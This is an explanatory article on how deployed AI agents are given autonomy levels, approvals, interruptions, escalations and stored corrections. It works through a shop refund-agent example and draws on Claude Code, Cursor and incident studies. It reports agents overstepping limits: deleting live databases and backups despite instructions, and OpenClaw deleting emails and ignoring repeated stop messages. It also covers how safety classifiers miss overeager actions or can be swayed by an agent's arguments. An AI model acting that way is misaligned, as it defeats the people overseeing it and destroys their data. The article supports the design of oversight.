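# Human feedback, correction and escalation for AI agents with limited autonomy

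## What autonomy levels, corrections and escalations are

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Organisations that deploy agents usually let them take on their own only some of the actions they are capable of, and reserve the rest for people. They also assign someone to watch the work, fix mistakes and answer the agent's questions. How well this works depends on both the agent and the person. Researchers have studied the person's role for nearly fifty years.

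People do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) gives two definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes a model that directs its own process and tool use. Another Anthropic text, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), defines agents more simply, in terms of tools. That definition suits this subject better because it does not require independence. If agents were independent by definition, a system that has to ask before every payment would not be one.

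### A refund agent and its reviewer

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refunds by reading claims, looking up orders and writing to customers. It may pay up to $100 on its own and must pass larger claims to a member of staff. That limit is part of the agent's *autonomy level*, the set of actions an agent may take without a person's approval, together with the role left to the person.

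The member of staff is the *reviewer*, who watches the agent, approves or corrects its actions, and answers its questions. Much of the literature uses the term "user" instead. That term suits a programmer with a coding assistant, but it is confusing in a shop, where the customer makes the request and someone else decides whether the agent may grant it.

Reviewers can step in before, during or after an agent's work. *Approval* is permission, given in advance, for one proposed action or plan, such as a $240 refund for a broken coffee machine. In an *interruption*, the reviewer stops or redirects an agent that is already working. A *correction* is feedback on what the agent did wrong or should have done instead, and it can come at any point, including weeks later. The categories overlap. A reviewer who turns down the refund and writes "this machine was out of warranty" has both withheld approval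 and given a correction.

*Escalation* is the agent's own decision to stop and pass a question or an action to a person. It is easy to confuse with a pause that a rule forces, which Safin and Balta (2026) call a checkpoint in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. A checkpoint happens at a fixed step whatever the agent has produced, whereas an escalation depends on the agent's assessment of the situation.

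The refund agent needs both a checkpoint and the ability to stop on its own. If the payment software holds every refund above $100 until someone approves it, that hold is a checkpoint. It is a simple case of a permission check (a rule or a separate model that allows or blocks an action before it runs). But if a customer splits a $240 claim into three claims of $80, no payment exceeds the limit, so the checkpoint isn't triggered. A person then sees the case before the refunds are paid only if the agent notices the pattern and stops.

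### Five roles for the person

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels, each named after what the person does. It illustrates them all with the same agent and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, varying only the person's part in the work.

At the first level, the person is an *operator*. The operator plans the work and makes the decisions, and the agent helps on demand, for example by suggesting search queries, summarising an article or completing a line of code. If the agent proposes an action, it waits for approval. At the second level, the person is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the person edits it directly and divides up the tasks, and the two work in parallel. The person can take over the agent's tasks at any time.

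At the third level, the person is a *consultant*. The agent plans and works for longer stretches, and asks the person for preferences and expert knowledge. The consultant can pause the agent, send it messages and ask it to redo a step, but may be unable to take over or edit the output by hand. At the fourth level, the person is an *approver*, and the agent contacts them only when it is blocked by a failure it cannot resolve, a missing password or a consequential action that needs approval. The approver can list in advance which actions need approval. At the fifth level, the person is an *observer*, who can read the activity logs but has no control other than an emergency off-switch.

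The difference between consultant and approver is the hardest to see. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent about to write up a report stops to ask the person a question in both cases, but it asks the approver a much narrower one. The agent may ask a consultant what they want the report to do, while it asks an approver to confirm the casual, bullet-pointed format it has already picked.

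When the refund agent works at the operator level, a staff member opens the claim for the coffee machine, asks the agent for the order history and a summary of the warranty terms, decides on $240, and tells the agent to pay. At the approver level, the agent reads the claim, checks the order and the warranty, concludes that the shop owes $240, writes up the case, and waits for the staff member to approve or reject the payment. If the machine had cost $60, the agent would have paid without asking for approval, and the staff member might never have heard of the claim.

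Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can set separately from capability. Two versions of an agent can have the same model and tools but different levels of autonomy. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which in practice is what the agent's tools let it do. An agent that runs calculations in the background unsupervised all day has high autonomy and very little agency. Autonomy and agency are still hard to choose independently. As Safin and Balta point out, the more an agent works alone, the fewer chances a person has to catch its errors, so a developer who raises autonomy will usually have to restrict the tools.

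An agent may not run at the autonomy level its developer configured. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that when human approval is a formality, the agent's actual autonomy is higher than the configured level. For example, a staff member who approves every coffee machine case without reading it is effectively an observer.

### Older scales and competing ones

The idea of grading automation comes from engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance and introduced a ten-step scale. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. Further up, it suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves; higher still, it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. At the top, it acts without regard to the person. The scale's obvious weakness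 is that it gives a whole system a single number. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the system into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For a $240 claim, the refund agent gathers the order history alone and recommends an amount, but it cannot pay without a signature. Parasuraman and colleagues also observe that automation changes human work and does not merely replace it. The shop's staff used to process refunds, and now they check them.

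No single scale has become standard since. In Feng and colleagues' scale, a level 3 agent consults a person as it goes. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), which caps an agent's level at the accountability its organisation is prepared to accept, a level 3 agent carries out multi-step tasks under supervision. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), it takes consequential actions autonomously within set bounds. That last paper states that its levels are not universal. Readers therefore learn very little from a level number alone, and more from a list of what the agent may do and what the person can still do about it.

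### Why the level belongs to a kind of action

Such a list will show that the refund agent has no single autonomy level. The staff member is an approver for a $240 refund but close to an observer for a $60 refund, with a log to read afterwards. The level should vary in this way because the case for human involvement depends on the properties of the action, and a single agent takes many kinds of action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 paper on AI in software security, lists five such properties, including how bad the consequences could be and how quickly someone must act. Of the five, the two that matter most in ordinary settings are whether anyone can undo the action and how easily anyone can tell that it was a mistake.

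Safin and Balta stress that an action's reversibility does not depend on who authorised it. A payment is hard to recover whether the agent or the head of customer service ordered it. Their scheme separates writes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, from those that are hard to undo, such as payments. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an instruction to freeze changes. A stored snapshot of the platform made it possible to recover the data.

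Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Claude, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls itself, and about half came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo, so an agent that handles refunds would have a higher share. Still, if a developer set one strict autonomy level for a whole agent because of a few dangerous actions, reviewers would spend most of their time approving harmless ones.

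Ease of detection is less obvious, and refunds are a good illustration. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim, the customer will often write back and complain. If it wrongly pays one, the customer has no reason to say anything, and the shop finds out only if someone checks. With both properties in view, the shop might set its levels like this:

| Kind of action | Can the shop undo it? | Who would notice a mistake? | Level |
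|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | The reviewer, if the case gets that far | Agent acts alone |
| Refuse a small claim | Yes, by paying later | Often the customer | Agent acts alone; complaints go to staff |
| Refund up to $100 | Rarely, but the loss is small | Nobody, without an audit | Agent acts alone; staff check a sample |
| Refund over $100 | Rarely, and the loss is larger | Nobody, without an audit | Staff approve first |

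The $100 limit caps what each undetected mistake can cost, but it does not make small refunds reversible. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends much the same approach. Developers rate every tool as low, medium or high risk based on reversibility, financial impact and whether the tool can change anything or only read. The guide lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight, at least until confidence in the agent has grown.

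### Once round the loop

A customer asks for $60 back on a lamp, and the agent pays because its autonomy level allows refunds of that size. Later that day, a reviewer sees in the log that the customer bought the lamp five months ago, although the shop accepts returns for only thirty days. The reviewer writes a correction telling the agent not to give refunds after thirty days unless the item is faulty.

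The correction comes too late to stop the payment for this lamp, so the shop can either ask for the money back or write it off. The correction affects later claims only if someone saves it as a written rule that the agent reads before each claim, or if developers collect it with many others and retrain the model. Otherwise, the agent may well pay for the next old lamp too.

Suppose the shop saved the rule. On Thursday a customer asks for a $45 refund on a kettle that was ordered 33 days ago and delivered 25 days ago. The rule doesn't specify whether the thirty days run from the order or from the delivery. The amount is far below $100, so no checkpoint is triggered, and the agent has to decide whether its doubt is worth a person's time. Developers can express this as an escalation threshold. If the estimated chance of being right is below the threshold, the agent asks instead of acting. Here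 the agent escalates, the reviewer answers "from delivery", and the customer gets the $45. The shop can then save that answer as a second rule.

After a few months, the shop has a record of how often reviewers had to change or reject the agent's work. Based on this record, the shop can raise the limit to $150, cut it to $50, or stop giving the agent one troublesome kind of claim. The process then repeats at the new level.

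### Volunteered and requested feedback

The reviewer volunteered the correction about the lamp, whereas the agent asked for the one about the kettle. Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its coding agent, suggest that people and agents stop the work for different reasons. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by people and 500,000 of its own completed turns. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive. Claude most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague request. So the agent tended to ask about options it had already laid out, while people often interrupted with information it had not asked for. Because these are coding sessions and a model did the sorting, the exact shares may not carry over to refunds.

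Feedback that people volunteer can catch errors the agent hasn't detected, but only if someone is looking. Silence from a reviewer can mean that the work was fine or that nobody read the log, and the agent cannot tell which. Reviewers also have to know that stepping in is their job. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over. Experience may help, as new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The gap exists partly because new users more often approve each step beforehand and so have less to interrupt.

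Requested feedback arrives before the action, and the reviewer does not have to find the problem first. But it covers only what the agent flags. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and Safin and Balta warn that escalations that are too frequent or too vague reduce people's trust in the system. Both kinds of feedback can also fail on the same case. With the three $80 claims, the agent may process each as an ordinary refund without asking, and the reviewer may miss three small payments among several hundred in the day's log.

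## Permissions, approvals and interruptions while an agent works

The refund agent's $100 limit is easy to enforce because every refund has an amount. Most agent actions have no such number. A coding agent, for example, runs shell commands, which are text instructions to a computer's operating system, and a single command could list a folder or erase a company's database. Developers therefore use several different checks in sequence, and Claude Code's are among the best documented.

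### One command through Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* takes an example from the company's internal incident log. A programmer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some stored on the programmer's own machine and others on a server the whole team shares. The agent lists the shared branches, picks out those whose names fit a pattern, and proposes a command to delete them.

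Claude Code first checks the command against fixed rules that the programmer or their employer wrote earlier. A deny rule blocks a command, an ask rule requires a person to approve it, and an allow rule lets it run. Claude Code checks them in that order and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model. Instructions in the prompt shape what the agent tries to do, but Anthropic points out that they do not change what Claude Code allows.

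Fixed rules can miss commands they were meant to block because they match the text of a command. A rule against commands that begin with "git push", which sends changes to the shared server, does not catch the same command with an option between "git" and "push", so the person who wrote the rule may wrongly believe it blocks every push.

If no rule matches, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files inside the project folder without further checks. A command to delete shared branches does neither, so it goes on to further checks.

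A sandbox, which users turn on separately, restricts what a command can reach once it runs. Anthropic's version lets commands write in the current folder but not change files outside it, and sends internet traffic through a proxy that permits only certain domains. It doesn't assess whether a command is sensible, so a sandboxed command could still wreck the project folder. Our branch command needs the network to reach the shared server. In auto mode, the agent has to name the hosts it needs, and if the next check approves them, the sandbox allows access to them for that command only.

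In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews each remaining action before it runs, a check that a person used to do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most individual and team plans started in this mode from August 2026. By November it was the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan.

The classifier works from the programmer's messages, the agent's commands and the project's instruction file. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because a fluent agent could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also withholds the results of the agent's tools, which may contain hostile text from a web page. As a result, if the agent deletes a job the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the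 name or made it up.

The review has two stages. The classifier first answers only yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. It goes over the same material again, reasoning step by step, only if it flagged the action the first time. The branch command fails the review because "clean up" does not name the shared copies, the deletion is hard to reverse, and the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

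The programmer's options after a block depend on its category. Most blocks are "soft", meaning the action runs if the programmer describes it directly and specifically. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force-push (overwriting the shared history), but "clean up the repo" does not. A "hard deny" holds whatever the programmer says in the conversation, so to go ahead the programmer must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. By default, hard denies cover data exfiltration (sending code or secrets somewhere external), and organisations can add their own rules.

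When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route, such as deleting only the local branches, or asks the programmer. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Auto mode resumes once the programmer approves an action.

This fallback works only if a person is there. When Claude Code runs unattended from a script, there may be nobody to ask, and Anthropic's engineers originally had the program shut down at that point. In the version Anthropic documented in November 2026, the blocked action still does not run, but the agent keeps working.

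A person who does get a prompt can attach a comment to the answer. If they answer "no" with a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and continues, but if they answer "no" without a comment in the main conversation, it stops.

The same sequence would suit the refund agent:

| Check | Branch command in Claude Code | Payment by the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | No rule matches | Block changes to bank details; hold refunds over $100 |
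| Sandbox | Limits files and hosts | Limits the agent to the order and payment systems |
| Second model | Blocks, because the request was vague | Could stop a third $80 payment on one order |
| Person | Answers if the agent asks or after repeated blocks | Approves or rejects the case |

The shop would probably have to write the $100 rule in code, because Claude Code's rules can match a particular value or a wildcard, but not "more than 100". In Anthropic's toolkit for custom agents, the shop could put that code in a hook, which is a piece of the developer's own code that runs on a proposed action before any of the rules are applied.

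### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the original classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But the second stage also let through some actions that the first had rightly blocked. On 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone further than the user authorised, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true rate with both stages could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

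In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It took "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push, or treated one earlier approval as covering later actions too. People make this mistake too. A new employee told by the head of customer service to "sort this customer out" may well take that as approval for a large refund.

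Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model and given it more information. In a two-week trial, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic made changes in response, the miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

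Whether such error rates are acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt. Few people seem to do that, and in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the people did. Among real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because users chose their own mode and those in auto mode may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

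Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. A developer who turns it on to get rid of permission prompts will therefore also get fewer escalations. None of these figures measure this effect.

### Cursor's Auto-review

Cursor, another company that makes a coding agent, has built a similar check called Auto-review. The main difference is that Cursor's classifier can open files in the project before deciding, whereas Anthropic's uses the conversation and the commands. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that whether a command that runs a script is safe depends on what is in the script. The drawback of opening files, presumably, is that a hostile file could influence the classifier.

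Cursor tuned the classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from about twelve hours of its own developers' sessions, plus invented cases of rare disasters such as reading secrets or touching live data. The team also ran the same case repeatedly. If the classifier allowed it six times and blocked it four, they concluded that the policy was too vague and tightened it.

Auto-review blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. It checks only a small share of all actions, because allowlists and sandboxing handle many of the others. When an action is blocked, the agent receives an explanation, as in Claude Code, and can often find another way. About 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. By contrast, Gomes and McPeak mention enterprise customers who had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.

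The 4% and 7% figures show that little friction remains, but they don't measure safety, because a classifier that let everything through would score 0% on both. Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate to compare with Anthropic's 17%.

### How users widen a level without deciding to

All these checks assume that the settings reflect what somebody wants, but often the settings have just built up over months of clicking. Claude Code's permission prompt for a shell command usually includes the option "Yes, and don't ask again". A programmer who picks it to get on with a task also changes the agent's autonomy level for months, because the choice saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in that project.

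Anthropic's figures for June 2026 show how far this had gone. Of the people actively using Claude Code in a terminal, 49.5% had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and that share was growing by roughly a percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command outright. Another 43% had rules for interpreters, the programs that run scripts, such as "any command starting with python". This sounds narrower, but a Python script can delete files or send them anywhere, so in practice it permits almost everything. (The wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule.)

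62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that bypasses permission prompts at least once. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that bypass mode. The 62% figure combines very different choices, since "don't ask again" is harmless when the command only runs a project's tests. The interpreter rules are better evidence that users grant more permission than they intend, because few people who write one are likely to think of it as permission to do anything.

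Auto mode partly deals with the problem by ignoring the broadest allow rules while it is on, but those rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Making auto mode the default was itself a change of level that most users did not initiate, although those who had already pinned a different mode kept it.

A shop could drift in the same way. If its approval screen had a box marked "don't ask again for this customer", a busy employee would tick it for a regular buyer with a $120 claim. The agent could then pay that buyer any amount, even though the written policy still set a $100 limit.

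### Anthropic's study of agents in use

People can give an agent more autonomy without losing control if they watch it instead of approving each step. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that experienced Claude Code users do this. The evidence comes from the same study of agent autonomy as the reasons for interruptions in the previous section.

The study used the sample of nearly a million tool calls and a set of interactive Claude Code sessions. Customers' agents had made the tool calls through Anthropic's public interface. The calls covered many industries, but Anthropic could not link them into sessions. It could follow the Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but nearly all of them were software work. Claude classified the material, and the researchers could not inspect the underlying records by hand because of privacy constraints.

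A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed, along with better models.

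People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% to around 9% of turns over a similar range of experience. Anthropic takes the two trends together as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent actively.

The reasons for stopping only partly fit this. As described earlier, people interrupted mainly to make corrections or because Claude was slow, but 7% of interruptions came from people who had received enough help to continue alone, 7% from people who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% from a change in requirements. About a third of interruptions had reasons outside the published list. Claude itself stopped to offer choices and clarify requests, and also to gather diagnostic information or test results (21% of its stops), ask for missing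 credentials or access (12%) and get approval (11%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

The other source found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic acknowledges that the study covers one company's models over a few months, and that the sample of tool calls over-represents agents that take many small steps. It also notes that some calls that looked risky were probably tests, and that a customer's staff may have reviewed work later, where Anthropic could not observe it.

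### Are experienced users still watching?

The rise from 5% to 9% is real, but it could have several causes other than closer monitoring. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, where more goes wrong. The figures also count only interruptions of running work, so they leave out cases where a newcomer refuses an action at a permission prompt. If refusals were included, newcomers might turn out to step in just as often.

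The most experienced users were also heavy users, who may have behaved differently from the start. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. If their turns are longer, each turn also gives them more time to interrupt, so the interruption rate per hour of agent work may not have risen.

The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". That seems too harsh for a rate that nearly doubled, although these users still didn't interrupt more than 90% of turns. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. One would hope to see both changes if the agent had improved. They also suggest that the number of interruptions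 is a poor measure of attention, since it depends on how much there is to correct.

Anthropic's later figures on what people turn down support its view better. Users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they do engage when asked about the direction of the work. The data show that experienced users are present and willing to step in, but not what share of the agent's mistakes they catch, because nobody counted the ones they missed.

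### How an interruption takes effect

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its context, which contains the request, earlier steps and their results, and chooses an action. The surrounding program runs the action and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats. When a reviewer types a message while the agent is working, the program adds that to the context too, and the model reads it before choosing the next action. The agent replans because of this new text, since nothing else about it has changed.

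So it matters a lot when a message reaches the agent. In GitHub's Copilot for the command line, anything typed while the agent is working becomes part of the current task, and GitHub notes that there is no separate queue. In Amazon's coding agent Kiro, a steering message reaches the agent at the next safe point, a queued message waits until the turn is over, and a cancel stops the current operation. Kiro's guide recommends cancelling when the user wants to stop and change direction at once. In Claude Code, pressing Escape interrupts the agent, and pressing it twice opens a menu for going back to an earlier point in the session. Going back does not undo emails or payments that have already been sent.

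Suppose the shop's reviewer sees the second of the three $80 refunds go out and types "stop, these are all one order". The message may prevent the third refund if it reaches the agent before its next step. If the message waits in a queue until the turn ends, the agent pays all three refunds before reading it.

### When the action has already run

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 documented incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure between people and agents. An incident could count under more than one kind. One of the two kinds that concern stopping an agent is "no timely intervention", in which someone can see the failure but has no real chance to prevent it. The agent was working with high autonomy in 54 of these 60 incidents.

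In one incident, a Cursor coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment and used an access token meant for managing web domains. Nobody had noticed that the token could also delete live data. A narrower token or an approval step before deletion would have helped. A better stop button would not have, because even a reviewer watching the whole time could hardly have reacted.

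The second kind, "intervention or handoff failure", covers cases where someone tries to stop the agent or take over but fails to regain control. Wang and colleagues count 42 cases, 17 of which involved high autonomy. In one of those 17, an Australian telecoms company's bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. The other 25 were mostly conversations in which a chatbot carried on after the user objected. Restricting an agent's autonomy therefore does not by itself ensure that people can stop it.

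These counts describe what reached the public record, and Wang and colleagues warn against reading them as rates. Failures that a company caught internally are mostly absent. The search also missed some relevant records. When they checked 280 of the records it had passed over, 23 belonged in the collection. All 23 fitted the existing categories, which is some evidence that the list of failures is complete, but doesn't show how common each one is.

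### The inbox that kept emptying

The best-known failed attempt to stop an agent in 2026 involved Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that ran on a small computer in her home, and told it to suggest what to archive or delete but not to act until she said so. The agent had handled a test inbox this way for weeks before she gave it her real one, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

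The real inbox was too large for the agent's context. When a context fills up, the program replaces older material with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. The agent began deleting emails after compaction had, according to Yue, removed the instruction to wait for her approval.

Screenshots that the programmer Simon Willison described on his blog show that at 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer to end the process.

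Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman describes the loss of the entire inbox, Wang and colleagues report the loss of more than 200 emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete. All three accounts trace back to Yue's own posts. Nobody disputes the basic sequence of events, but it isn't clear why the stop messages had no effect. They may have waited in a queue while a long command ran, or the agent may have received them and continued anyway.

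The loss of the original instruction is easier to learn from because it can happen in other systems. Claude Code's classifier treats a remark such as "don't push" as a reason to block an action, but it rereads the conversation before each action to find such remarks. Anthropic warns that compaction can remove them and recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee. Yue's instruction also existed only in the conversation. If the agent had been given permission to read her email but not delete it, it could not have deleted any, even after losing the instruction.

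The shop can likewise set the refund agent's limit in the payment software, which enforces it whatever the agent does. If "never pay more than $100" is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the limit holds only while that sentence is in the agent's context and the agent follows it.

People also need a way to stop an agent from outside the conversation. Yue regained control by ending the whole process, and Wang and colleagues repeatedly find the same pattern, in which people can hand over a task or shut the agent down but have very few options in between. The shop would benefit from a button that freezes payments but lets the agent keep looking up orders and drafting replies. A reviewer who only suspects a problem would be much more willing to press it than to turn off customer service on a busy afternoon.

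### Predicting when a person will step in

An agent could try to anticipate an interruption and ask first. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, trained models to do this for agents that operate websites.

Twenty people aged 20 to 30 each completed 20 tasks with an agent in their browser. Half the tasks came from a standard set, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami under $2,000, and participants chose the rest. The agent proposed each click or entry, and the person could let it proceed, pause it or take over. The 400 recorded tasks included 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by people.

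Participants stepped in when the agent made a mistake, got stuck or went against a preference, and when a page was too hard for it to use, for example because of a complicated menu. Some preferences only emerged during the task. A person who had asked for toothpaste might not think to name a brand until the agent was about to choose the wrong one.

Huq and colleagues sorted the participants into four styles. "Hands-off" users hardly ever stepped in. "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the job themselves. "Hands-on" users stepped in often, and "collaborative" users stepped in selectively and consistently handed control back. Four groups from 20 people is a weak basis for a general typology, but the differences are plausible, and they matter for design because a question that a collaborative user welcomes may annoy a hands-off one.

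At every step, the model predicts whether the person would intervene, based on the history so far, a screenshot, a text description of the page and the agent's proposed action. Huq and colleagues fine-tuned two openly available models on 1,247 steps and tested them on 251 others. They excluded the hands-off users because those users provided no interventions to learn from.

In the main result, this training raised the models' accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points, mostly because the untrained models did so badly. Before training, the larger model, Gemma 27B, predicted an intervention at nearly every step and was right 23.9% of the time. After training, it was right 85.3% of the time. But people intervened at only about one step in seven, so a program that always predicts "no intervention" would also be right 85.3% of the time.

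The test set had 37 steps at which a person stepped in, and each trained model found only 8 of them. When Gemma did predict an intervention, it was right half the time. Huq and colleagues also scored timing from 0 to 1, rewarding a prediction at exactly the right step and penalising early false alarms more heavily the further off they were. The trained Gemma scored 0.303, barely ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet with no special training, at 0.293. Always asking scored 0.151.

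The user study was more encouraging. Huq and colleagues built the predictions into the browser agent, so that it asked for help only when the model expected the person to step in. They invited all 20 original participants back. Four came, and 12 new people brought the total to 16. On six questions about effort, control, speed and fit with their preferences, the average rating was 36.8% higher than for the earlier agent.

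This result is preliminary, as Huq and colleagues acknowledge, because the study had only 16 participants. Twelve of them were newcomers who had never used the earlier agent, so most of the comparison is between different people at different times. The ratings also measure satisfaction, and people may have liked the new agent mainly because it interrupted them less. The study did not report whether more mistakes went unnoticed as a result.

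A deeper problem with using this method for oversight is that the model learns from when people intervened, and people intervene only when they notice something. Suppose the shop trained such a model on its reviewers' past interventions. It might learn to ask about late returns, which reviewers often catch. But if reviewers had always overlooked claims split into three payments of $80, the model would learn that nobody objects to those and let them through.

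## Keeping corrections as written rules and memories

A correction that is only in one session's context disappears when the session ends. Claude Code starts every session with a fresh context, so a programmer who explains the team's naming conventions on Monday has to explain them again on Tuesday, unless the explanation is in a file that the agent reads. Anthropic's documentation describes two kinds of file for this, one that people write and one where the agent takes notes on corrections and preferences as it works. Both normally go into the context at the start of each session.

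The shop saved its rule about old lamps by hand, which is manageable for a few corrections a week. With several reviewers and dozens of corrections a day, software has to do it. The software must detect when a message contains a correction, turn it into a rule, and record who gave it and where it applies. Later it must retrieve the rule for the claims it applies to, and change or delete it when the shop changes its mind. Most failures at these steps leave the agent no better than before, but a mistake about where the rule applies can make it worse.

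### One correction, three possible rules

Suppose a customer returns a $130 coat that doesn't fit. The agent proposes to refund $142, including $12 for shipping, and the reviewer rejects the payment with the comment "do not refund shipping on this order". The software could store that comment in three ways:

| Stored for | Right if | Cost if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This order | The customer already got the $12 back because the parcel was late | The agent refunds shipping on the next coat too |
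| This customer | The customer has a trade account that excludes shipping | A regular customer loses shipping refunds because of one late parcel |
| Every refund | The shop never refunds shipping | If the policy has exceptions, customers with faulty goods pay for shipping |

Of the three rules, only the one that matches the reviewer's reason is right. The wording fits the narrowest one best, but people write about the case in front of them even when they have a general policy in mind.

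Either mistake can go unnoticed. If the rule is too narrow, the reviewer will see the problem again on claims above $100, but nobody will see it on smaller ones. If the rule is too broad, some customers will complain, but a customer who gets back $130 out of $142 may not bother. The reviewer could set the rule's scope on the approval screen by ticking "this order", "this customer" or "everyone".

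Scope also includes the exact conditions under which a fix is right. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), which describes a method for storing tested corrections, gives the example of a database query for people aged at least 18 that wrongly leaves out the 18-year-olds. The fix is to include the boundary value, which helps with later "at least" queries but would make a query for people strictly above 18 return wrong results. The method therefore saves the condition together with the fix.

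### How TellOnce writes and applies a rule

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, built a system that manages corrections for a coding agent without changing the agent's model. A model first checks each user message for a possible correction, and flags unclear cases too. When it flags a message, the system reads the recent conversation to work out what the user meant and compares that with its existing rules. It can then reuse, revise or replace a rule, or add a new one. Every change must be supported by the user's own words, and the system removes a requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back.

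The system determines a correction's scope from its wording. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for the project, but "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" creates no lasting rule. If the scope is unclear, the system doesn't activate a rule. It would presumably apply "do not refund shipping on this order" only to that order, so a reviewer who meant every refund would have to say so.

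TellOnce then tries to turn the rule into a check. For a simple requirement such as a word limit, the check is ordinary code. If the rule needs interpretation, a model applies written criteria that cover when the rule applies, what evidence to look at and what counts as a violation. Before using a check, the system generates three to nine test cases, and a separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers. Any disagreement sends the check back for revision. If a rule is clear but TellOnce cannot build a reliable check for it, the agent still receives the rule as guidance.

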